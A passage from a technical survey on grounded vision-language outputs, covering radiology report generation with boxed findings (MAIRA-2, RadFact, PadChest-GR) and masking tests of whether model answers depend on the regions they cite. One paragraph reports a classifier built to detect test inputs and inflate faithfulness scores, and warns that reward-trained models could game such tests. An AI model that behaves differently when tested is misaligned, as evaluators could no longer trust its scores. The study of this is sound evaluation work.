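It also helps to tell readers what kind of checking a region requires. *VisProve* (2026) labels each cited region as a quotation, a compression or an inference. Readers can check a quotation by reading the box, but to check an inference, such as a profit margin derived from two tables, they have to look at both regions and do the calculation.

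It's worth testing a product on your own documents before choosing it. A useful test covers at least one fact from running text, one from a table, one from a chart without a caption and one from a scan. It also includes a fact that appears twice and a question the document can't answer, which should produce no citations.

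## Writing radiology reports with boxed findings

A radiologist who examines a chest X-ray writes a report with a findings section, which lists what the image shows. In grounded report generation, a model writes this section and marks the findings on the image. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, define a grounded report as a list of sentences that each describe at most one observation and have zero, one or several boxes:

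- "The heart is enlarged" has one box, around the heart.
- "There is fluid around both lungs" has two boxes, one on each side.
- "There is no pneumothorax" has no box. (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.)

Normal findings often have no single location to box. To confirm that there is no pneumothorax, for example, a reader has to check the edges of both lungs. The annotation rules also omit boxes for normal structures in a definite place, such as a heart of normal size, and for abnormal findings without a specific location, such as haziness throughout the lungs. A sentence without a box might therefore describe a normal finding, a widespread one, or one that the model failed to locate. Boxes also don't reveal findings that the model missed, because the report has no sentence about them.

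The format also limits what a report can include. GPT-4 prepared the training data by splitting reports into single observations and removing interpretation. In reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, this removed over 96% of mentions of pneumonia, because pneumonia is a diagnosis radiologists infer from what they see. As a result, a grounded report may box a cloudy area without naming the likely disease.

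### How MAIRA-2 works

Microsoft's MAIRA-2, from June 2024, was the first model to write a full findings section for chest X-rays and draw boxes around findings on the image. It needs only the current frontal X-ray but can also use a side view, the previous frontal X-ray with its report, and notes on why and how the current X-ray was taken. An image encoder turns each X-ray into 1,369 patches, and a language model with 7 billion parameters writes the report.

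MAIRA-2 has 100 tokens for horizontal positions and 100 for vertical ones, and writes four of them per box. Kosmos-2 instead has one token per grid cell, which would require 10,000 distinct tokens at this resolution.

Bannur and colleagues trained the model on three tasks at once:

- Findings generation, or writing the section without boxes (437,805 examples)
- Grounded reporting (72,226 examples)
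- Phrase grounding (817 examples)

About 96% of the grounded reports came from USMix, a private collection from US hospitals. Other researchers can download the model but can't repeat its training.

### RadFact step by step

Two radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words, so matching words is a poor test of a report. RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced with MAIRA-2, compares the meaning of the sentences and then their boxes:

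1. A language model splits both reports into single-finding sentences, unless they already have that form.
2. A language model takes each generated sentence and decides whether the reference report entails it, meaning that the sentence must be true if the reference is. It also lists the reference sentences it used as evidence. The share of entailed sentences is the logical precision.
3. The same model checks each reference sentence against the generated report. The share of entailed sentences is the logical recall.
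4. For each entailed sentence with boxes, a program compares those boxes with the boxes of the evidence sentences. The sentence passes if at least half of its boxed pixels are inside the evidence boxes.
5. The grounding score is the number of sentences that pass, divided by the number of boxed sentences with correct text. The spatial score divides the same number by all boxed sentences. Each has a precision and a recall, depending on which report's sentences are under test.

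Suppose the reference report has five sentences. The model misses one finding and puts one box on the wrong side.

| Reference sentence | Reference box | Model's text | Model's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is enlarged. | Yes | Right | Right |
| There is fluid around the left lung. | Yes | Right | On the right lung |
| There is a nodule in the right upper lung. | Yes | Missing | None |
| There is a healing fracture of a left rib. | Yes | Right | Right |
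| There is no pneumothorax. | No | Right | None |

- All four generated sentences are true, so logical precision is 4/4, or 100%.
- The generated report covers four of the five reference sentences, so logical recall is 4/5, or 80%.
- Three boxed sentences have correct text and two of them have a correct box, so grounding precision and recall are both 2/3, or 67%.
- The model boxed three sentences, so spatial precision is also 2/3.
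- The reference has four boxed sentences, so spatial recall is 2/4, or 50%.

If the model had also invented a boxed finding, logical precision would fall to 4/5 and spatial precision to 2/4, but the grounding scores would stay the same. The spatial scores therefore measure text and box correctness together for boxed findings.

The half-of-pixels rule is more lenient than IoU for both precision and recall. A tiny box inside the correct region always counts as correct for precision, and a box around the whole image always counts as correct for recall, so reporting both scores helps reveal boxes that are too small or too large.

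The table gives MAIRA-2's scores in percent, with precision before recall. GR-Bench is a test set from the private data, and PadChest-GR is public.

| Test set | Logical | Grounding | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-Bench | 74.1 / 72.8 | 68.8 / 90.6 | 33.5 / 34.2 |
| PadChest-GR | 56.0 / 51.4 | 80.2 / 76.6 | 37.1 / 23.8 |

MAIRA-2's missing and wrong findings are a bigger problem than its misplaced boxes. Its grounding scores are good, but they leave out every boxed sentence with wrong text. Dividing spatial precision by grounding precision gives the share of boxed sentences with correct text, about 49% on GR-Bench. The share for all sentences is higher, at 74%, probably because statements such as "There is no pneumothorax" are easier to get right. The same division for recall shows that the model's text covered only about 38% of the boxed findings in the reference reports.

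On GR-Bench, the model's grounding recall is high but its precision is lower, which suggests that its boxes are too large. Most of the private training boxes followed slightly different guidelines from the test set, which led to fewer and larger boxes, and the model may have learned to draw boxes the same way.

A grounding score can improve as a model gets worse at describing findings. When Bannur and colleagues left findings generation out of training, logical recall on GR-Bench fell from 72.4% to 64.9%, while grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. The model described fewer findings correctly but located a larger share of those.

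RadFact also treats the reference report as complete, so a true finding that the radiologist left out counts as an error, and it ignores how serious each error is. High logical scores can be misleading on collections of mostly normal X-rays. MAIRA-2 had a logical precision of 71% on one such collection, IU-Xray. But *RadMatch* (2026), which counts errors per report, gives it 0.369 errors there, compared with 0.381 for a fixed report that describes everything as normal, a difference within the margin of error. On MIMIC-CXR, MAIRA-2 clearly beat the fixed report, with 2.28 errors to 2.53. An all-normal report is therefore a useful baseline in any evaluation.

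A thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports and accepted 123 of the 135 sentences unchanged. Of the 25 errors, 15 were omissions. The review covered only the text, so it doesn't show whether the boxes make reports easier to check.

### PadChest-GR and what radiologists disagree about

*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) is a public dataset of grounded reports for 4,555 chest X-ray studies from one Spanish hospital. GPT-4 extracted single findings from the original reports and translated them into English. Fourteen radiologists then checked the studies and drew the boxes, with two radiologists for each finding. The dataset has 7,037 sentences about abnormal findings and 3,422 about normal ones.

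Radiologists drew no box if it would have covered more than half of the image. Of the abnormal findings, 11.7% have no box. Nearly all enlarged hearts have one, but the 22 images with osteoporosis or low bone density have only two boxes for these findings.

Where both radiologists drew boxes, the median IoU between their annotations was 0.530. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject a large minority of the second radiologists' annotations. Some of the disagreement is about style, since one radiologist may draw several small boxes for a pattern scattered through the lung and another may draw a single large one.

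Even this figure excludes the strongest disagreements. About 970 of the boxed findings have no second set of boxes, probably because one radiologist drew none. When only one radiologist drew boxes, that radiologist's annotation becomes the official one, so a model that leaves the finding unboxed gets no credit for agreeing with the other radiologist. Coelho de Castro and colleagues also released the second annotations, so an evaluation could score a model against both.

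The dataset has few images of some serious conditions. Only ten show a pneumothorax, so a good overall score is almost no evidence that a model reports that finding well.

### Phrases with no region or several

Phrase grounding for X-rays long followed the convention from photographs that each phrase has exactly one box. But in the PadChest-GR test set, 41% of sentences need no box and 12% need several. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) drops that convention. Its model, MedGrounder, takes an X-ray and a sentence, proposes five boxes with confidence scores, and keeps only those above a threshold, so it can return no boxes.

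MedGrounder was first trained on Chest ImaGenome, an automatically labelled dataset that links report sentences to parts of the body. One sentence saying that three conditions are absent is linked to six boxes. Zhang and colleagues removed the boxes from sentences describing normal findings and had a language model keep only the most specific regions. This cut the number of boxes from 2.4 million to 427,000. The model put a box on every sentence that needed none when trained on the original links, but left 86.5% of those sentences unboxed when trained on the cleaned ones.

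They then trained it on sentences with boxes drawn by radiologists. The table gives the percentage of PadChest-GR sentences for which each model returned exactly the right set of boxes, at an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Model | No box needed | One box | Several boxes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransVG, always one box | 0 | 54.4 | 0 | 25.3 |
| MAIRA-2, grounded reporting | 91.0 | 45.8 | 14.9 | 60.7 |
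| MedGrounder | 89.7 | 47.6 | 24.5 | 62.2 |

MedGrounder used 7,315 human-annotated phrases, about a tenth as many as MAIRA-2. Its clearest advantage is on findings with several boxes, though it still gets three-quarters of those wrong. The last column needs careful interpretation because a model that never drew a box would score 41% there.

A model can also leave normal sentences unboxed without using the image, because the word "no" in "There is no pneumothorax" is enough to show that no box is needed. The experiment doesn't test whether MedGrounder would leave a nodule unboxed if a report generator had invented it, so a builder shouldn't treat its boxes as confirmation that a finding is real.

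MedGrounder can add boxes to the output of any report generator. Combined with MAIRA-2's text-only mode, it had a spatial F1 of 28.2, compared with 27.9 for MAIRA-2's own grounded reports. It takes 73 milliseconds per image, so it is a practical option for a team that already has a good report generator.

Findings without clear edges are still hard to box accurately. On MS-CXR, another public dataset, MedGrounder's boxes were exactly right for every enlarged heart but for only 16.7% of lung opacities (cloudy areas). A looser score, which counts a box as correct if its centre is in the right region, was 73.0% for opacities. The model often finds the area but draws different borders from the annotator. For such findings, it makes sense to report both scores and to show readers a soft highlight instead of a sharp rectangle.

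More training data can make box placement worse if the annotators followed different conventions. Adding PadChest-GR to the MS-CXR training data lowered the exact score for fluid around the lungs from 50.0% to 14.3%, because annotators placed those boxes differently in the two datasets. The test has few examples of each disease, but a builder should still compare annotation conventions before merging datasets.

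### What has overtaken MAIRA-2

Newer systems beat MAIRA-2 on particular tasks, but none clearly replaces it for all uses. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) reports that MAIRA-X does better than MAIRA-2 on report text in MIMIC-CXR.

*CURE* (Messina, Villa and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on public data only. On PadChest-GR, the model's grounded reports had a mean IoU of 0.265, compared with 0.256 for MAIRA-2. That difference is within the margin of error, and the model's text was weaker than MAIRA-2's. The gap was much larger when the models were given a phrase to locate, with 0.453 for the new model and 0.280 for MAIRA-2. However, MAIRA-2 had learned phrase grounding only from MS-CXR, and Zhang and colleagues found that it located PadChest-GR phrases better in its grounded reporting mode. On MS-CXR, *CURE* reports 0.552 for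 its own model and 0.495 for MAIRA-2, but Bannur and colleagues had reported 0.547 for MAIRA-2 on what appear to be the same 176 phrases.

CURE's training also addresses a side effect of boxing only abnormal findings. A model that mostly sees boxes next to abnormalities may learn to report an abnormality in any region it is asked to describe. When Messina and colleagues asked MAIRA-2 to locate and describe the left collarbone, it reported a nonexistent abnormality in 59% of cases. Their model, which was also trained on normal descriptions of each region, did so in 1%. For the heart, however, their model's rate was 26% and MAIRA-2's was 2%.

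Asking MAIRA-2 for boxes also changes its text. On MIMIC-CXR, Messina and colleagues found that recall for 14 types of finding fell from 0.533 without boxes to 0.397 with them, while precision rose from 0.578 to 0.639. The boxes may not be the cause, since the training reports for its grounded mode came from other hospitals with their own reporting styles. Either way, a builder should score the text in the mode the product will use.

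### Findings that depend on several areas or an earlier scan

A radiologist may need to look at several parts of an image to support a single sentence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built RadCarve to address this problem in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*. It first predicts sets of body regions that belong together, such as both lower lungs, and then writes the text for each set from the features of those regions. When they replaced the sets with single regions, recall for the 14 types of finding fell from 0.507 to 0.393 while precision hardly changed, which means that splitting up the evidence mainly caused the reports to omit findings.

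In a test of whether the text depended on the whole set of regions, the correct text was more likely with the full set than with its best single region, with one region removed, or with the same number of other regions. This is better evidence that the text relies on the regions than a box written after a sentence, although the features of one region can carry information from the rest of the image. RadCarve also had higher clinical scores than both modes of MAIRA-2 on the Chest ImaGenome test set, with about a ninth of the parameters. But its boxes mark body regions, so a reader who learns that a nodule is in the right upper lung still has to find it.

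Some training data omits part of the evidence. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses a language model to insert region boxes into existing text, and instructs it to keep only the most clinically significant box when several would appear in a row. A comparison between the two lungs could then cite only one of them.

A statement about change can only be supported by comparison with an earlier scan. A box on today's X-ray can show fluid around a lung, but not that the amount has increased. Under the annotation protocol for MAIRA-2, annotators draw boxes on both images when the earlier one is available. If a finding has resolved, they mark it on the earlier image and mark the same place on the current one. MAIRA-2 itself draws boxes only on the current frontal X-ray. Its reference boxes therefore can't fully support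 a claim about change, even if they are in the right place.

Training data can teach a model to describe changes since an earlier scan even when it has no earlier scan to compare. In PadChest-GR, 629 sentences describe how a finding has changed, and 323 of them belong to studies without an earlier image. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without earlier scans, it still referred to them about as often as the reports in its data did. Training with earlier scans made the model much less likely to mention them when they were missing.

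MAIRA-2's score for detecting fluid around the lungs fell from 71.4 to 64.7 without the side view and the notes on technique. Its text can therefore depend on an image on which it never draws boxes. A product that shows region citations for such a model should also list the other images and notes the model received.

### Grounded reporting on CT

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, so the region for a finding is usually a three-dimensional mask. The public dataset ReXGroundingCT has 8,028 pairs of findings and masks from 3,142 chest scans. *Decouple and Reason* (2026) tests a model on this dataset and counts a finding as located if the Dice overlap is at least 0.1, which corresponds to an IoU of only about 0.05. A model can therefore get a high hit rate by finding roughly the right place, even if its outlines are poor.

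*Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) obtains masks without extra work from radiologists, who already mark some findings on a single slice during routine reading. A segmentation model extends each mark through the scan, and stored metadata link it to the matching sentence. Existing models did poorly on a benchmark made this way, but a model trained on such data did well. The approach probably favours findings that radiologists usually measure, such as tumours, over diffuse disease.

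These systems locate findings that someone has already written down. *VoxTell* (2025) also turns free text into 3D masks, so a builder could run it on generated CT reports, as with MedGrounder on X-ray reports.

Systems that also write the text often mark larger areas. The model in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) produces report text and masks of body regions, but an outline of the liver doesn't show where in the liver a lesion is. RadGrounder, from *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026), works on single slices and draws one box around all structures of the same type. If lymph nodes appear on both sides of the body, the box also covers everything between them.

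## Testing whether the answer depends on the cited region

A radiologist can confirm that a box surrounds an enlarged heart, but the box doesn't show that the model used that part of the X-ray when it wrote "The heart is enlarged". To test that, you have to change the image and see whether the answer changes. The masking test does this by hiding the cited region and running the model again.

Some answers change when you cover any part of an image, so a test that hides the cited region also needs a control that hides an equal area elsewhere. If both masks change the same number of answers, the test gives no evidence that the cited region mattered more than other parts of the image.

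### The masking test step by step

1. Run the model on the original images. Save each answer and the regions it cites, and keep the items that have a correct answer and at least one region.
2. Black out the cited regions and run the model again with the same question.
3. Go back to the original image, black out boxes of the same sizes in other places, and run the model a third time.
4. For each mask, calculate the flip rate, which is the share of the correct answers that became wrong. The gap is the flip rate for the cited regions minus the flip rate for the control.

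Suppose a model names the shop correctly in 800 photographs and cites a region each time. Hiding the cited regions makes 200 of the answers wrong, a flip rate of 25%. Hiding equal areas elsewhere makes 48 wrong, or 6%. The gap of 19 percentage points shows that the answers depended far more on the cited regions than on other patches of the same size. The model may also have used the cited region in the other 600 photographs. For example, it may have read the name on the sign at first, and on the awning once the sign was hidden.

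Both flip rates are worth reporting, not just the gap between them, because the gap can't be larger than the flip rate for the cited regions. If hiding those regions changes only 2% of the answers, the gap can be at most 2 points, whatever the control.

Small samples can mislead. With true flip rates of 10% and 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap could extend up to 7.5 points either side with 100 correct answers, and up to 2.4 points with 1,000. Questions that share an image have related results, so the calculation should treat them as one group.

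### What hiding a region or showing only that region can prove

A region is necessary for an answer if the model can't give that answer when you hide the region. It is sufficient if the model still gives the answer when you show it only that region. A sufficiency test also needs a control, in which the model sees only an equal area from elsewhere in the image. Using both tests is more informative than using either alone.

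| Cited region hidden | Only the cited region shown | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The region holds the evidence, and nothing else in the image replaces it |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needs this region and others, such as two tables for a profit margin |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The same evidence appears elsewhere, or the model can answer without the image |
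| Answer stays | Answer changes | The answer depends on something outside the region |

Neither test can prove that the region supports the answer, since a model can depend on the wrong region, such as another person's umbrella. Sufficiency also doesn't prove that the model used the region when it had the whole image. For example, the model may have read a shop's name on the window in the full photograph, and read it on the sign only when everything else was hidden.

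Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, ran both tests on Qwen3.5-4B, using questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. Hiding the regions that annotators had marked as evidence lowered accuracy by 22.1 points more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. When the language model received only the encoded patches inside the marked region, it answered 60.7% of questions correctly, about the same as with the full image (60.1%) and well above its score with an equal number of other patches (38.0%). Because annotators chose the regions, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have cited them itself.

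### Earlier tests on text and images

Researchers have hidden parts of images to explain a model's output since at least 2014. The two scores that work on vision-language models later borrowed come from text. *ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark for language models that highlight the words behind a decision. It separates plausible highlights, which match those that people choose, from faithful ones, which the model actually relied on. It measures faithfulness with two scores, where p is the probability the model gives to its original answer:

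- Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)
- Sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words only)

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film review is positive and highlights the word "superb". Removing that word lowers its confidence to 40%, so comprehensiveness, the confidence lost without the highlighted text, is 0.50. Keeping only that word lowers its confidence to 85%, so sufficiency, the confidence lost with only the highlighted text, is 0.05. Faithful highlights should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extended the two scores to written explanations in vision-language tasks.

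*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) introduced a similar metric for images, FPVG. It runs a model with all the objects in an image, then with only the objects annotators marked as relevant to the question, and then with only the other objects. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same with the relevant objects and changes with the irrelevant ones. Many models did worse on this metric than systems that answer by symbolic inference. FPVG needs these annotations, and its developers had not explored how it behaves when they are ambiguous. It matches the annotated objects with those a detector finds, so its settings may need adjusting for a new detector. It also tests reliance on objects chosen by people instead of the model-chosen regions used in a masking test of region citations.

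A model can also get good scores on such tests without relying on what it highlights. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gave a text classifier an extra component that detects which kind of test input it has received. On one dataset, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65 even though the highlights were random, while the classifier's F1 score on its real task stayed at 58.2. This matters for models like those in *Evidence-RL* (2026), whose training rewards them when hiding an evidence region makes their answer less likely. A fair test of such a model would use a different kind of mask from the one in its training.

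### Hiding the boxes that video models cite

In November 2026, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy applied the masking test to regions that models had cited themselves (*Does the Model Use What It Cites?*). They trained small video-language models, based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, to write a chain of steps before each answer. Every step contains a question, an intermediate answer, a time span and a box. The models receive 16 frames from each video.

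The training chains came from two sources. CLEVRER consists of simulated videos of simple objects colliding, and it includes programs that compute the answers to its questions. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran these programs to get correct steps with exact boxes. NExT-QA consists of real videos without boxes, so a larger model that already had the correct answer wrote the steps, and Grounding DINO drew boxes around the people and things named in them.

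They then blacked out either the cited boxes or boxes of the same size at random positions on the same frames. The table gives the flip rates as counts per 1,000 correct answers. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures, so some are off by one from the differences between the counts shown.

| What they hid | Answers that flipped | Flipped with an equal area hidden elsewhere | Difference |
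|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER: cited boxes | 97 | 45 | 53 |
| NExT-QA: cited boxes | 23 | 21 | 3 |
| NExT-QA: named entities on every frame | 102 | 55 | 47 |

The first two rows each combine five models, but not the same five. One model in both groups shows the same contrast. Hiding the regions it cited flipped 165 of every 1,000 correct answers on CLEVRER, compared with 77 for the control. On NExT-QA, the numbers were 28 and 25. A small model's answers can therefore depend on the regions it cites in one dataset and hardly at all in another.

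Checking the boxes' positions would not have revealed this. On NExT-QA, 60–62% of the cited boxes matched what Grounding DINO found for the named entity at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 17–19% of random boxes of the same size. On CLEVRER, the four models trained on its chains put 76–78% of their boxes on the right object, according to the annotations. The NExT-QA check was lenient because the same detector had produced the training boxes. When one of the researchers checked 301 steps by hand, the box was on the named entity in only 52% of them. But poor placement doesn't explain the small gap. Even where every cited box matched what the detector found, the gap was between −1 and 11 per 1,000, depending on the model.

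The answer format also lowers the NExT-QA numbers. The models output "yes" or "no" for each option separately, and four out of five options are wrong. Hiding part of a video rarely turns a correct "no" into a "yes". Among correct options only, hiding the cited boxes flipped 36 answers per 1,000, and the control flipped 29. On CLEVRER the numbers were 90 and 40, so the two datasets still differ.

On CLEVRER, models that wrote no chains depended on the annotated evidence about as much as models that wrote them. The boxes therefore mark pixels that affect the answer, but writing the boxes may not be what makes the models depend on those pixels.

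### When one box hides only part of the evidence

On NExT-QA, Grounding DINO found the named entities on an average of 14 of the 16 frames, while a citation covered only two. If a model cites a dog on two frames and you hide it there, the dog is still visible on about twelve others. So the answer can stay the same even if the model originally used the cited frames.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore hid every entity named in a chain, on every frame where the detector found it. As a control, they hid boxes of the same sizes elsewhere on the same frames. Hiding the named entities flipped 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. The model's final choice among the five options changed for about 35% of the questions it had got right, compared with 20% for the control. The answers therefore depended on the entities that the chains named, even though they hardly depended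 on the boxes.

Redundancy is probably an important part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. If it were, the gap should be larger when the citations cover more of the frames that show the entity, and this was true for only one of five models. The training chains also gave the models little reason to use the boxes. They attached the same steps to the correct option and to a wrong one, and 92 of 100 chains that one researcher checked only located and described things, without explaining what caused what. (The test on every frame covered only two models, and none without chains.)

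Still images can also repeat evidence. If ROSSI is on the sign, the awning and the window, hiding the sign alone tests only whether the model needs that copy. To test whether it needs to read the name at all, you have to hide all three, and use a control that hides three areas of the same size elsewhere. In a document, you have to find every place where the fact appears. Methods that label evidence by masking have the same problem.

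### What can go wrong, and how to deal with it

A photograph with a black rectangle is unlike most of what a model saw in training, so the answer may change just because the input is strange. The control corrects for this if both masks look equally strange. Repeating the test with another kind of mask also helps. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the region that a question was about, then covered it instead. Qwen3-VL-8B's output barely changed for 41.5% of questions with the blur and 42.0% with the covering, so the kind of mask made little difference in that test.

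Another option is to remove the object with an image editor, which fills in a natural background. But the editor may alter other details, so this test needs a control in which the editor processes the image without removing anything. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) included this control for Qwen3.5-9B. When the model reasoned before answering, removing an object changed 13.8% of its answers and the control changed 8.0%, so more than half of the apparent effect was not due to the missing object.

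The shape of a mask can reveal the answer, since a black mask that follows a dog's outline still looks like a dog. In *Seeing without Looking*, Qwen3-VL-32B answered that an object was present in 96% of the original images, 90% with a mask over its exact outline and 74% with a black box over it. The box also hides some of the surroundings, which may account for part of the difference. For questions about what an object is or whether it is there, a box is safer.

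The control can overlap the cited region, which makes the two masks more alike and can shrink the gap. On NExT-QA, the cited boxes were large, and the random boxes covered 38–40% of their area on average. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy looked only at items without overlap, the gap was still between 0 and 6 per 1,000. The simplest remedy is to place controls outside the cited region. *Evidence-RL* uses several such controls per image and compares the effect of hiding the evidence with the average and spread of the controls' effects. If a region covers more than half of the image, there isn't room for an equal area elsewhere, so those items should be reported separately.

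A control that avoids the cited region may still be too easy if it covers only empty background. One of the CLEVRER models put 15% of its boxes on the right object, yet it had a gap of 30 per 1,000. When the control covered another object, the gap fell to 7, with a confidence interval that included zero. Covering the model's boxes apparently mattered no more than covering any other object. For the other four models, the gap remained between 34 and 83. A builder should therefore place at least some controls on other objects, or on other lines of text in a document.

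Many answers don't require the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models describe images they were never given and score highly on image benchmarks without any images. Masking can't reveal what such an answer depends on. The remedy is to run each question without the image and report the masking test separately for answers that change. On NExT-QA, 29% of correct answers flipped when every frame was black. Among those, hiding the cited boxes flipped 4.5% and the control flipped 3.9%, so guessable answers don't explain the small gap.

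The run without an image should use the normal prompt, because in *Mirage*, models did markedly worse when told to guess than when the prompt implied an image was there. Empty replies should be counted separately, since counting them as wrong answers would make the model seem to depend on the image more than it does. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of questions without the image and 38.4% with it.

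Multiple-choice questions also need a correction for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses this formula:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%. A model that scores 70% with the image and 40% without it is 45 points above chance with the image and 15 points above without it, so its retention is 15/45, or 33%. Dividing 40 by 70 without subtracting chance would give 57%.

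The second run may also write a different chain and cite different regions. On NExT-QA, models cited the hidden box again in only 14–17% of steps, and usually moved to another place on the same frame. Even under the control, they cited the same box in only 52–55% of steps. The test should therefore hide the regions cited in the original run and score only the new answer. You could force the model to keep its original chain, but if the chain already contains "the sign reads ROSSI", the model can copy the name without using the image. Answers can also change because of random variation in the output. If the service doesn't allow fixed outputs, you can run the original image twice and measure how many answers change without a mask.

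Finally, some experiments hide patches after the vision encoder has processed them. By then, the encoder may have mixed information from the bakery's sign into the patches around it, so removing the sign's patches may not remove all the information about the sign. *Seeing without Looking* acknowledges this problem in an experiment where removing 75% of the patches lowered accuracy on one benchmark by only about 3%. The same problem could affect the sufficiency result of Wang and colleagues, because the patches inside their marked regions may have carried information from the rest of the photograph. Editing the pixels before the image enters the model avoids this problem.

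Hiding a region is also the wrong test for some claims. Take "the bakery is to the left of the bank". If you hide the bakery, the claim no longer makes sense. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) hides the object for claims about what exists or what it looks like, but mirrors the whole image for claims about left and right. A true claim then becomes false, and a model that relies on the image should reject it. (Mirroring also reverses any text, so it doesn't suit questions that involve reading.)

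### Whether explanations mention what mattered

The masking test measures whether the region a model cites affected its answer. Another approach is to find something in the image that affects the answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* does this for written explanations without boxes. The researchers use an image editor to remove one object from a photograph, then compare how far the probabilities of the answers moved with whether the explanation mentions that object.

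They measure the movement by adding up the sizes of the changes in probability and dividing by two. Suppose the probabilities for "bakery", "bank" and "chemist" go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The changes are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the movement is 0.3. They then correlate these movements with mentions of the object. The correlation is positive if explanations mention objects more often when removing them has a larger effect.

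The study tested eight open models with up to 38 billion parameters on two datasets totalling 5,307 pairs of images. On questions about everyday photographs, the average correlation was 0.30 when the model answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.20 when it reasoned first. On the other dataset, where the model judges whether a photograph supports a statement, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.13. All four correlations are weak. Reasoning written before the answer could have influenced it, yet it was a poorer guide to what mattered than an explanation written afterwards.

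The researchers also tried a simpler score, which counts a failure only if the answer changes and the explanation leaves out the object. Every model that answered first scored around 0.95. But a model that never mentions the object would also score 0.95 if only 5 of its 100 answers changed. Papers that report this kind of score should also report how many answers changed.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) checks every step of a model's reasoning instead. A program extracts the claims in each step, and object detectors and trackers check them against the video or images. The Step Grounding Rate is the average share of claims that pass. On questions about short videos, GPT-4o had a rate of 71.8% and answered 77.3% of the questions correctly. Across eight models and three benchmarks, models with a higher rate also kept more of their accuracy on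 unfamiliar data (correlation 0.83).

Despite the name of the method, this rate measures whether the claims are true, not whether the answer relied on what they describe. A model could describe a scene accurately and still guess the answer. Rahman and colleagues therefore also altered the videos. Hiding or removing relevant objects lowered Video-LLaVA's accuracy by 19.8 points, while changing irrelevant things lowered it by 3.8 points. This is similar to a masking test, but it alters objects relevant to the task, not specifically those the model named.

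Their reliance score is harder to interpret because it uses the drop in the Step Grounding Rate instead of the drop in accuracy. If the program checks claims against the altered video, a large drop could mean that the model relied on the video too little. For example, suppose a model outputs "there is a cup on the table" and you remove the cup. If the model ignores the video and repeats the sentence, the claim is now false and the rate falls, whereas correctly describing the table as empty keeps the rate high. Changes in the answer are a clearer sign of reliance.

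### Still images and larger models

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a self-citation test on still images with larger models. Each of six models answered a question and explained its answer, and an image editor then changed something the explanation had mentioned. In one example, a model said it recognised a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings.

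A model passes an item if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited image. Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, passing 60% of the items, followed by GLM-4.6V (106 billion parameters) with 57%. The other four passed between 44% and 51%. Answers fit the edited image more often than explanations did, so models sometimes updated the answer but still cited evidence that the edit had removed.

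The benchmark sensibly allows for redundant evidence. If a model recognised a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it is allowed to give the same answer after the headlights are removed, as long as it stops citing them. But another language model has to judge whether the remaining evidence is enough. With GPT-5.2 as the judge instead of Qwen3-235B, Gemini's score fell from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.2 also chose which details to edit, so the change of judge may not account for the whole difference. Two people who scored the same edits agreed on 88% of them, and the automatic score matched theirs in 94% of the cases where they agreed.

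Ding and colleagues selected questions where an edit was likely to matter, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. They found that explanations often don't fit the edited image. But they made no matching edits elsewhere in the image, so their results don't show how much more the answers depended on the cited details than on others.

Zhang tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters on still images, using a detector to find the region each question was about and then blurring it. The probabilities for the next word hardly changed for 40–97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter model was no more sensitive than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead, the share of questions with little change fell from 41.5% to 6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the model did use images but often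 didn't need that region. The detector chose regions based on the question, so they may differ from the ones a model would cite.

None of these studies tested a current leading model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, by hiding the boxes it cited for its own answers. Anyone with access to the model could run this masking test, because it needs only images and outputs. With one control per image, 1,000 questions take at most 3,000 runs, plus 1,000 without the image to find which answers the model can guess.

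## Comparing the cited region with the model's internal signals

Researchers who have a model's weights can go further than the masking test by using the model's internal signals to check whether the image patches that mattered are the ones in the cited box. Most of this work uses open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, because the strongest models' weights are not public.

### What researchers can read from inside a model

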